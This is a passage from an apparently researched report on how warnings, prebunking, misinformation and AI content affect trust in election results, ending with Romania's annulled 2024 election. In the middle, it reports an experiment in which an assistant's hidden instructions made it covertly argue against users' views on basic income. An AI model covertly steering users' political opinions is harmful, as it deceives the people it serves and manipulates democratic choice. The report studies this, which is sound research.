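- Almost no voters, some voters or most voters could recognise AI content.

This gives 27 versions, with about 130 people assigned to each. Participants then said how confident they would be in the integrity of the results, how likely they thought it was that AI had influenced the outcome, and how satisfied they would be with the state of democracy there. The researchers predicted that people would trust the election less when AI falsehoods were common and more when voters could recognise them. They also expected findings from an electoral commission to earn the most trust.

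The experiment should detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between single versions. It should detect a smaller difference, about 0.12, between all the people who read that falsehoods dominated and all those who read that they were rare, with about 1,170 people in each group. A difference of 0.12 is roughly the size of the drop in satisfaction after the alarmist article in the United States. But Biddle and colleagues commit in their plan to treating an effect as meaningful only if it shifts the average by 0.3 points on a four-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100, so the American drop of 3 points would not count.

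The trial's registry entry lists no paper or data, and the team does not appear to have published any results. A companion experiment also covers Canada. Sanhueza, in *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity*, says it aimed to find out how electoral authorities, the media and policymakers could discuss the risks of AI without eroding trust, but gives no figures.

The American experiment with infographics suggested that raising the subject does harm in itself. The Australian experiment can't test this, because every participant read about an investigation into AI. When its results appear, they can show whether an alarming finding does more harm than a mild one.

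### Explaining the safeguards

The experiments with the best results gave people facts about how officials protect the vote. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) ran three of them in the United States and Brazil, where defeated presidents had claimed fraud and their supporters had stormed government buildings.

The first experiment involved 3,772 people in the weeks before the 2022 US midterms. One group read prebunking articles adapted from a page on CISA's website that contrasts rumours with reality. The articles explained how officials protect postal ballots and drop boxes, test voting machines and keep the voter rolls up to date. Each opened with a warning that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters". A second group read about Republican judges, governors and officials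 who had confirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and a third read about unrelated subjects such as sauces and hiking.

The researchers asked whether Biden was the rightful winner, the most direct question about a real result in any of these experiments. In the comparison group, which read about sauces and hiking, 71.8 percent said that he definitely or probably was, compared with 75.4 percent after the prebunking and 76.1 percent after the Republican testimony. Among Republicans, the shares were 32.5, 38.5 and 43.8 percent. Gains of six to eleven points are a lot for a few short articles, given that Republicans had heard one story on the subject for two years. But most Republicans still rejected the result, and in December and January the researchers could no longer detect either effect on this question, though the prebunking did have some lasting effect on beliefs about fraud.

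The Brazilian experiment, in February 2023, gave similar results. Confidence in the 2022 election was 56.6 percent in the comparison group, 63.4 percent after articles about the voting system, and 64.2 percent after statements from allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro. Among his warmest supporters, both raised confidence from 20 to about 28 percent.

#### Facts with and without a forewarning

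The prebunking articles in the first two experiments combined facts with a forewarning. In a third experiment, back in the United States in January 2023, Carey and colleagues gave some participants the articles with the forewarning and others the articles without it. Compared with a group that read about other subjects, people who read only the facts improved on five of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud. People who also read the forewarning did not improve significantly on any of the six.

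The third experiment supports the conclusion that the facts produced the benefit and the forewarning added nothing, but the evidence doesn't show that the forewarning cancelled the benefit. The versions with and without the forewarning differed significantly from each other on only one of the six measures. The shares of people who were confident in the 2022 election were also nearly identical, at 87.1 percent with the forewarning and 86.8 percent both without it and in the comparison group. In the first two experiments, the articles raised confidence even though they contained a forewarning.

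One result suggests that the forewarning did harm. Among Republicans, the share who believed false statements about elections fell from 41.3 percent to 19.7 percent when they read the facts alone, but only to 24.4 percent when they also read the forewarning. Carey and colleagues suspect that the forewarning made Republicans sceptical because many of them regard fact-checkers as partisan. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's control group, Republicans were also much more inclined than others to say that politicians who represent them often face false accusations of spreading misinformation. They may therefore hear a sentence about groups that mislead voters as another accusation.

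#### Before and after a real election

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-generated prebunking around the 2024 US presidential election. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered American voters took part. Some had a conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot or read a GPT-4o article, either of which explained why rumours about non-citizen voters or dead people on the voter rolls were wrong. The others got AI material on a different subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours. A week after the vote, between 11 and 15 November, 4,385 of them answered the questions again.

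After reading the rumours, people who had not received the prebunking agreed with them slightly more than before, by 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while people who had received it agreed slightly less, by 0.13 points. This is rare direct evidence of how much a message protects people who later encounter the false claim. Most of the effect on belief in the rumours remained after the election, and it extended to rumours the prebunking had not covered.

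Confidence in the national count also rose, by 0.16 points, with the largest gain among Republicans (0.25). After the election, the gain had shrunk to 0.08 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Donald Trump had won in the meantime, and Republicans' confidence had risen by about one point relative to other voters', after adjusting for other differences. That shift was several times the effect of the prebunking.

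Prebunking did not change people's confidence that officials would count their own ballot or those in their county correctly. Linegar and colleagues think this is because the rumours were about the country as a whole. The result is consistent with people trusting their own polling place but distrusting others.

General warnings and explanations of safeguards seem to affect different attitudes. Alarming articles about disinformation make people think worse of the campaign, and perhaps of the country. Facts about drop boxes and voter rolls make people more confident in the count, which should strengthen losers' consent. Officials can't offer the same reassurance about AI persuasion. They can explain how they test a voting machine, but they have no comparable procedure for making sure that nobody believed a faked video, and nobody would want them to supervise what voters believe.

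### One message and an imagined defeat

Almost all of these participants received only one warning or reassuring message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of repeated warnings to add up over time, but people might equally get used to them, and the experiments can't show which happens. The control groups had also heard years of warnings already, so these experiments measure only the effect of one more. If earlier warnings had already done the damage, another would look harmless. Experiments on reassurance have the same problem, because one article competes with everything a person has heard before.

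The experiments often use imaginary elections. In the scenarios used by Tomz and Weeks and by the Australian team, participants had no real candidate who had campaigned for months and lost. They could react more calmly to an invented defeat than to a real one, or more harshly, since distrusting an election in an invented country has no consequences for them.

Few researchers asked directly about acceptance. Carey and colleagues asked whether the winner of an election almost two years earlier was rightful, but they were testing corrections, not alarm. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested alarm, but they asked about acceptance as a principle, and their study was too small. If the true effect of an alarmist article on their acceptance question is the 0.10 points they estimated, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, ten times as many as they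 had.

Linegar and colleagues reached several thousand voters just before a presidential election and found four out of five of them again a week after it. Researchers could use the same design but give some voters an ordinary warning about AI interference instead of the prebunking. After the election, they could ask voters whose candidate had lost whether they accepted the result.

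## What false and AI-made content does to trust in results

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, one alarming article about disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy by about 3 points out of 100. Whether a warning is worth that drop depends on how much damage disinformation does to people who haven't been warned.

False content calls a result into question directly only when it is about the vote itself, such as a story about shredded ballots, while a lie about a candidate casts doubt on the campaign. Researchers have studied fraud claims closely since 2020. They have also measured how well AI persuades people, but mostly about policies, and there is little direct evidence on how AI-made claims about the count affect trust.

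### Public beliefs and expert ratings in 82 elections

Mauk and Grömping (2024), in *Online Disinformation Predicts Inaccurate Beliefs About Election Fairness*, compared what the public believed about the fairness of 82 national elections with what experts thought. The public's answers came from the World Values Survey (2010 to 2014 and 2017 to 2020) and the European Values Study (2017 to 2020). The experts rated how fair each election was and how much disinformation people spread about it. Mauk and Grömping assigned the same expert ratings to everyone surveyed about a given election, and used the fairness ratings to judge whether the public was right.

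People were mostly right about whether elections were fair, but where there was more disinformation, their beliefs were less accurate and more polarised, among winners as well as losers. *Election integrity across Europe* describes the study as an exception in a field that has mostly tried to identify problems with elections and ways to combat them.

People's beliefs about an election can become less accurate without average trust falling. Suppose that experts give two elections 80 out of 100 for fairness. In the country with little disinformation, most people give their election between 70 and 90. In the other country, half the public gives it 60 and half gives it 100. Beliefs there are less accurate and more polarised, but average trust is the same. Disinformation can also raise trust where it ought to be low, and Mauk and Grömping mention the fear that dictators use it to make their elections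 look fair. Their study is therefore better evidence that disinformation distorts beliefs than that it lowers trust in sound elections.

It also can't show that disinformation caused the distortion. Although many thousands of people answered the surveys, there are only 82 elections to compare, and countries with a lot of disinformation differ from the others in many ways. They may have more hostile parties, weaker newspapers or a history of rigged votes, any of which could divide the public. Politicians may also choose to spread fraud claims where their supporters already distrust elections. And experts may conclude that there was a lot of disinformation because they watched a country quarrel over a result, in which case their ratings would partly reflect the public's divisions and could not explain them. The surveys ended in 2020, so none of the disinformation came from today's AI tools.

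### Misinformation websites after the 2020 US election

Dahlke and Hancock (2022), in *The Effect of Online Misinformation Exposure on False Election Beliefs*, surveyed 1,194 American adults twice around the 2020 presidential election and collected more than 21 million records of their web browsing. People who had visited misinformation websites were "4.2% more likely" to falsely believe that the results were fraudulent. The figure was 12.6% among conservatives, and there was no effect among liberals.

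These percentages can be read in two ways. If 30 percent of people who never visited such sites believed in fraud, "4.2% more likely" could mean that 31.3 percent of visitors did (30 multiplied by 1.042) or that 34.2 percent did (30 plus 4.2 percentage points). The second reading is more plausible, because the method Dahlke and Hancock used normally produces a difference in probability when the outcome is a belief that people either hold or don't. But the wording also allows the first reading, under which the effect on the whole public would hardly matter.

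The method, double machine learning, has two stages. The researchers use everything they know about a person to predict whether she will visit misinformation sites and, separately, whether she will believe in fraud. They then compare the errors in the two predictions:

*belief − predicted belief = θ × (visits − predicted visits) + the rest*

If people who visited more than predicted also believed more than predicted, θ is positive. Comparing people with what was predicted for them removes the influence of any characteristic that the researchers recorded, even if that influence is complicated, but not the influence of things they didn't record. For example, a man whose brother convinces him in mid-November that Donald Trump won may then look for websites that agree. The data would show visits and belief rising together, although the brother caused both.

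Dahlke and Hancock also estimated that each visit raised the likelihood of the false belief by 0.03 percent. If every visit counted equally, the average effect of 4.2 percent would take 140 visits. A single visit therefore hardly matters. The people at risk are those who return day after day, and they probably already had strong views.

#### How many people read about fraud

Misinformation sites cover many subjects, so a visit to one doesn't show that the visitor read about election fraud. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, examined the individual articles in the browsing records of 1,596 Americans from 13 September 2020 to 29 January 2021. They used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find the articles about election fraud and judge how far each one challenged the fraud claims. Most Trump supporters,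 the group most likely to believe in widespread fraud, had opened no article on the subject.

| Web browsing around the 2020 election (Lavigne and colleagues) | Biden supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any article about election fraud | 55% | 48% |
| Saw an article that challenged fraud claims with evidence | 45% | 36% |
| Saw an uncritical article on an untrustworthy site | 11% | 26% |
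| Fraud articles seen, median person | 2 | 0 |
| Fraud articles seen, average | 33 | 18 |
| Articles challenging the claims, average | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Articles not questioning the claims, average | 5.5 | 8.9 |

The averages are far above the medians because a few people read dozens or hundreds of these articles. Articles that questioned the claims at least a little got 73 percent of all views of fraud articles. Trump supporters read as much news as Biden supporters did, but less of it was about fraud.

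Combining Lavigne and colleagues' figures with Dahlke and Hancock's gives a rough estimate of how much of the belief in fraud the websites could explain. On the more alarming reading, visiting misinformation sites raised belief among conservatives by 12.6 percentage points, assuming the visits caused the whole increase. About 26 percent of Trump supporters saw an uncritical fraud article on an untrustworthy site, so the increase among all Trump supporters would be about 3 points. Even if all of them had visited such sites, it would be 12.6 points. Carey and colleagues found in late 2022 that about two-thirds of Republicans who had read nothing about the election beforehand did not call Joe Biden the rightful winner. The websites could account for a small part of that at most.

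The estimate leaves out Trump, the most obvious source of the belief. Browsing records don't show what people saw on television or heard from friends, and Lavigne and colleagues left out social media. Someone who opened no article about fraud may have heard the president allege it every day for two months. Their finding means only that most Trump supporters probably didn't get the claims from web articles, and they may still have heard them elsewhere.

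Lavigne and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which politicians' claims of fraud lowered confidence in elections. In one of them, Berlinski and co-authors showed Americans unfounded claims of voter fraud by prominent Republicans soon after the 2018 midterms. Confidence in elections fell, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but support for democracy did not. An alarmist article produced nearly the opposite pattern in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment. Satisfaction with democracy fell, but acceptance of results showed no clear change. Fraud claims seem to damage an attitude closer to losers' consent than warnings do.

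Corrections from mainstream news did not measurably restore trust in Berlinski's experiment. Lavigne and colleagues had more success with a fact-check in January 2021, when they gave a random half of 3,847 Americans a shortened Associated Press article that rebutted five of Trump's claims. The article lowered belief in false statements about the election by 0.20 points on a four-point scale, or about 7 points out of 100, and did so regardless of party or opinion of Trump. The two results are compatible, since someone can stop believing a particular claim, such as one about voting machines with foreign servers, and still distrust the count.

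Even if fact-checks work on the people who read them, many people went on believing in fraud. Lavigne and colleagues shuffled their data to find out why Trump supporters saw fewer articles that challenged the claims. In the data, they made both camps equally likely to choose fraud as a subject, then gave them the same mix of news outlets, and finally had them choose the same articles within each outlet. Subject and outlet explained most of the gap, as Trump supporters mostly paid less attention to the subject or got their news from places that seldom challenged the claims. Skipping fact-checks in the outlets they already read explained little.

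### Why AI mattered less than people predicted in 2024

Trump's claims of fraud in 2020 did not depend on AI. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay similarly argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than generative AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024.

Simon and Altay begin with the difficulty of persuading voters. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, with little evidence that it changed many minds. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. An eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had detectable effects on turnout, but they were much smaller than commentators tend to assume. People who make propaganda with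 AI can produce material more cheaply than these campaigns did, but they face the same audience.

Simon and Altay give four more reasons. The intended people are hard to reach because they already have more to read and watch than they have time for. Messages that AI tailors to individual voters have had limited effects, and campaigns have used them less than expected. Party loyalty, income and social ties shape votes far more than any single message. People also choose whom to listen to, so a video from an unknown account is at a disadvantage.

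In one experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This made no detectable difference to how legitimate people thought the election was, to their turnout, or to their views of the candidates. The advertisements were ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show that fakes are harmless. But it suggests that six weeks of partisan messages, many of them presumably misleading, have little effect on how legitimate people think an election is.

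Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI made about 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' posts about the 2024 presidential election on the social network X. If that is right, it supports Simon and Altay, since AI images were common and the predicted harm still didn't happen.

Their argument is weaker for chatbots, though, because most of their evidence is about messages that people receive passively, such as television advertisements and social media posts. A chatbot can find out what a voter thinks and answer her objections for as long as she keeps talking, and the chatbots of 2026 are much better than those of 2024.

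### Persuasive chatbots and how rarely they get the chance

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the humans chose their issues, researched in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could tie with it. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

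Chatbots are less persuasive about candidates whom voters already know. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two earlier sets of experiments, describes results by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot improved opinions of a candidate only among people who initially opposed that candidate. The chatbot was less persuasive when it discussed the candidate's personality than when it discussed policies, and least persuasive in the polarised United States.

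In these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a machine that is trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, much like the commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. On 4 August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

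- One group kept the ordinary assistant for eight more weeks.
- In another, hidden instructions made the assistant argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The remaining group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

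Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. They estimated that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would move 21 percent of voters and the covert campaign 1 percent. The margin of error for the covert campaign (−1.6 to 3.7) includes zero.

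The assistant seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to hear about it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never heard about it. The assistant brought up the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, usually in passing. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

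Some users also noticed. People in the covert group rated their assistant as more biased and more inclined to persuade than those who kept the ordinary assistant did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to manipulate its users would presumably lose more of them.

The experiment may overstate or understate how persuasive an AI assistant could be. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and which comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, so persuading people about a well-known candidate would probably be harder. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them. On the other hand, they changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a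 study and might see persuasive material.

#### Elections as a subject of conversation

Elections don't come up much either. About 0.7 percent of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform were about the midterms. They also cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote. At the 0.51 percent rate, someone having ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

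Counts of AI conversations may understate how many people consult AI at least once. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey by a foundation of American political consultants. One in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, but only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source.

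These results are about persuasion before a vote. After a disputed election, losing voters might well ask a chatbot whether officials had counted the votes honestly. That conversation would be more like the open one in the experiment than the covert one, and the chatbot's answer would matter a great deal. It is mildly reassuring that chatbots refused to endorse fraud claims in the Brennan Center's tests.

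Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how such conversations achieve this. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) conclude that a general warning helps people resist persuasion by AI. They randomly showed some people the warning before a conversation in which an AI tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. In their second study, another group also learned that particular AI's motives. This evidence favors warnings, and the experiments on alarmist articles could not detect the benefit because their participants did not go on to talk with a persuasive AI.

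### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns used AI on a large scale in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, had found 33 such ads worth about $20 million by May and at least 164 worth just under $80 million by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Xinhua reports that the count had reached 220 ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a final total of $187 million, with 90 percent of the ads from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

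Spending on AI ads has risen several thousandfold since 2024, but it is still a small share of all campaign advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts total spending for the cycle above $7 billion by 29 October, so AI ads made up less than 3 percent of it. The true share is higher, because researchers counted an ad only if it carried an AI disclaimer, if journalists or an advertising tracker had reported it, or if their own staff had spotted and confirmed the AI. They could easily have missed an ad with well-made AI images and no disclaimer. But even if the count missed three-quarters of the spending, AI ads would make up only about 11 percent. Some of the rise since 2024 may come from people looking harder, but that can't explain an increase this large.

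Most viewers got no notice that they were watching AI content. In September, 69 percent of the ads the project had found carried no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports a similar figure in October, above 70 percent. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's directors, attribute the missing disclaimers partly to the patchwork of state laws.

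Gueorguieva and colleagues used AI detectors to analyze text and images from the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to Congress between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns frequently did not disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents. Across all races, candidates in states that ban or require labels on deceptive AI content did not use measurably less AI than candidates elsewhere, although those running for federal office used modestly less. The overall result is unsurprising because the laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, and much campaign material isn't deceptive. For example, a candidate's chatbot-written biography doesn't mislead voters about her policies. Because the detectors make mistakes, the estimates are better evidence of a trend than of exact amounts.

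The imbalance between the parties' use of AI ads may matter more for losers' consent than the total number of ads. If nine in ten AI ads came from the Republican side, a Democrat who lost a close race had more reason than a defeated Republican to say that fakes had cheated her. The autumn's warnings about AI would have made that complaint sound more plausible. Yet confidence in elections rose after the midterms, according to the States United Democracy Center's survey, although campaigns had just spent several thousand times as much on AI ads as in 2024. Perhaps confidence rose because of who won.

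This agrees with Simon's later view in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts that AI can persuade but thinks it unlikely to change election results significantly in the near future. He is more worried that it will gradually erode trust in institutions. A single election can't test that, and a slow decline caused by AI would be hard to distinguish from the one already under way before generative AI.

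### Lies about candidates and lies about the count

The AI ads that drew the most attention in 2026 were about candidates. Xinhua describes one that showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, and another that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America". According to PolitiFact, a group called Citizens for Sanity ran six ads in Texas with AI-generated content mocking the Democrat James Talarico, including a lifelike version of him saying that Jesus was a "radical feminist".

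A voter who learns that such a scene never took place has good reason to be angry with whoever paid for it, and perhaps to think less of the campaign, but she has learned nothing about whether officials counted the votes correctly. Even in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, the allegations of interference were about the campaign, not the vote count. A voter who rejects a result because of a fake about a candidate has to assume that many people saw it, believed it and changed their votes because of it. The evidence on persuasion is against the last assumption, at least for a single ad.

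A fake about the vote count can make a voter think her side was cheated even if she doesn't assume that other people are gullible. For example, she might see a genuine-looking video of an election worker stuffing ballots into a box. The Brennan Center's tests showed that AI tools can make such content easily, but the tests didn't measure how many people saw it in 2026 or how it affected anyone's trust.

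AI may not add much to a fraud claim. In 2020 millions of Americans came to believe there had been election fraud without any AI-made evidence, because a president they trusted said it had happened. People may accept or reject such a claim based on whether they trust its source, with or without a video. Linegar and colleagues also found in an experiment that a single ordinary written rumour has a small effect.

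AI-made content might also lower trust in results. Fraud claims usually lack evidence from a particular place, and AI can now fabricate it for any county within minutes. Election officials can refute a faked video of their own office, but they may need hours to check who was on duty and where the cameras were, and a candidate who wants to contest the result can use that time. Such a fake would matter most in the days after the vote, when voters on the losing side are working out why they lost.

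How many people such a video reaches probably depends on who repeats it. No major party leader in Australia repeated the 2025 video of an official supposedly erasing votes, and most voters there trusted the count. Trump's fraud claims in 2020 had less evidence behind them than a video, but they reached nearly everyone.

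## Disputed elections in which interference was alleged

If false claims about an election do the most damage when a party leader repeats them, disputes should depend more on what leaders say than on what was faked. Most disputes fit this pattern. The main exception is Romania, where judges cancelled a correctly counted vote in December 2024 because of a suspected online operation.

### How often losers reject a result

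Between 2020 and 2024, a losing candidate or party rejected the outcome of almost 20 percent of elections, according to *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024), a report by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. The report also found that one in five elections faced a court challenge over the same period and that opposition parties boycotted one in ten. These groups probably overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

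The court cases were most often about voting and the counting of votes. AI-made propaganda affects neither directly, except where it keeps people from voting. The tally also starts in mid-2020, before most people could make a convincing fake at home, so much of it can have nothing to do with AI.

Some losers were right to dispute the result. In Venezuela in 2024, Edmundo González contested the official result (Inquirer), and the opposition published copies of tally sheets from most polling stations to show that he had won. In Georgia that October, the opposition, election watchdogs and the country's president all rejected the official result as rigged, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy worldwide faces its ninth year of net decline*. By contrast, International IDEA, as quoted in Truthout's *Quality of elections has suffered globally for 8 consecutive years*, called Donald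 Trump's attack on the 2020 US result "one of the most extreme examples" of election denial. Rejecting a result is therefore not always a failure of losers' consent, because nobody has a duty to consent to a stolen election.

It is also unclear what counts as rejecting a result. The political scientist Svitlana Chernykh raises this problem in *Parties and Post-Election Disputes*, which introduces a project to collect data on such rejections. A party that files a petition, loses and accepts the ruling has arguably shown consent, because it used the legal procedure. Chernykh's *When Do Political Parties Protest Election Results?*, based on new democracies in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, therefore separates parties that go to court from those whose protests go outside the law and often turn violent.

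Chernykh studies the decisions of parties, while the experiments on warnings measure the opinions of voters. Voters who have lost faith in a result can do little about it until a party calls a protest or hires a lawyer, and parties have their own reasons for doing so or not.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most pollsters had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a reformist, came second with 19.18 percent, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu and Lasconi were to meet in a run-off on 8 December.

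Another losing candidate, Cristian Terheș, challenged the result, and the Constitutional Court ordered a recount. According to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024), the court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified security service reports. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the first round and ordered the whole election to start again. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) describes the ruling as unprecedented in European constitutional history and deeply concerning in a state governed by the rule of law.

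#### The published evidence

The domestic intelligence service reported that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The service also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election computer systems. Officials compared the online campaign with Russian operations in neighbouring countries, but they published no proof that Russia had directed it.

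The court cited "multiple irregularities", including violations of campaign finance rules and unequal opportunities for the candidates. It also objected that the campaign had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence without disclosing it, in breach of electoral law.

There is little evidence for the court's claim about AI. The main allegations in the published reports concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and the way TikTok's algorithm had promoted the content, none of which requires a deepfake or a chatbot. The court's wording may be defensible because a recommendation algorithm is a form of AI, but a Romanian who read that AI had manipulated the election would probably not have pictured a recommendation algorithm. No one showed that the cyberattacks had changed any votes, and the recount had just confirmed the tally.

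#### What came out later

Two weeks after the ruling, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the paid TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate in the race. The party acknowledged commissioning a campaign but denied intending to help Georgescu. If the report is right, part of what looked like a foreign operation began as a domestic campaign that went wrong.

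Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible links between Georgescu and Russia. Intelligence services often can't publish their best evidence, so a lack of published proof doesn't show that Russia did not interfere. But voters who have to give up a result can judge the case only on the published evidence.

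In September 2025 prosecutors indicted Georgescu and others for an attempt against the constitutional order, over a plan for violent unrest after the annulment. The charge does not help establish whether the TikTok campaign won him the first round.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's request for an injunction, according to Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025). The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, took a position more favorable to him. Its urgent report of January 2025 set out when a court may cancel an election but did not judge the Romanian ruling itself, as the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* explains. The Commission wrote that voters "must trust that their vote is final", as quoted in JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards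 for invalidating elections* (2025). It said that a court should not rely on classified intelligence alone, and that the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have changed the outcome. The final version, adopted in March, limits annulment to "extraordinary situations", according to Ernst in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*.

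The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH went further, arguing in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* that the ruling failed the commission's tests, that the court could still revise it, and that parliament should urgently change the law. The commission also proposed milder remedies. According to G4Media's summary, it said that states should apply campaign finance rules to social media and regulate the labelling of online election advertising, and that platforms should disclose who pays.

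#### Could the campaign have changed the outcome?

The vote counts help in applying the commission's test. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third just behind Lasconi, and would have missed the run-off only if he had fallen behind both. For the TikTok campaign to be the reason he got through, it would have had to win him roughly 350,000 votes, or about two-thirds as many if it took them equally from Lasconi and Ciolacu. That would be a large effect for a campaign costing a few hundred thousand dollars, given that American campaigns spend billions without moving many votes. But the American evidence comes mostly from contests between two parties that everybody knows. Romanians were choosing among more than a dozen candidates, and many had barely heard of Georgescu. Persuasion should work best under those conditions.

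The contest for second place, however, was so close that Ciolacu would have advanced to the runoff if 1,371 of Lasconi's voters had chosen him instead. An operation far too weak to create a front-runner, or bad weather in one county, could have decided whom the front-runner faced.

The rerun offers some further evidence. The authorities barred Georgescu from it in March 2025, and on 4 May another nationalist, George Simion, who had campaigned against the annulment, won 41 percent of the first-round vote. He and Georgescu together had won about 37 percent in November, so the nationalist vote had grown even though the TikTok accounts were by then widely known. The accounts may never have mattered much. Or the annulment itself may have angered people into voting for Simion, in which case we can learn little from his total about what happened in November. His vote share is also a crude measure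 of opinion on the court's decision, since people had many other reasons to vote for or against him.

Turnout in the run-off on 18 May was about 65 percent, up from 53 percent in the first round, so the annulment had evidently not persuaded most Romanians that voting was pointless. The pro-European mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat Simion by 53.6 to 46.4 percent. Simion conceded that night, but two days later he asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The court had annulled the previous election on the ground of foreign interference, but this time the judges unanimously rejected the request.

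Simion's petition is the clearest example of official alarm giving a losing candidate an argument. The court had established that interference in a campaign could justify annulling an election even if the votes were counted correctly, and Simion tried unsuccessfully to use that precedent after losing the next election. His case shows how the harm might occur better than any survey response does, because he relied on an official act, the annulment, rather than on the general idea that AI is dangerous. If officials had instead published the TikTok evidence, fined whoever broke the finance rules and let the run-off go ahead, he would have had much less to draw on.

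The idea of losers' consent also fits the Romanian case poorly, because the annulment put at risk the consent of those who had done well in the vote. Georgescu's voters had won the first round. Lasconi, who had qualified for the run-off, condemned the annulment, while Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed qualifying, called it the only correct solution.

### What leaders achieved without AI

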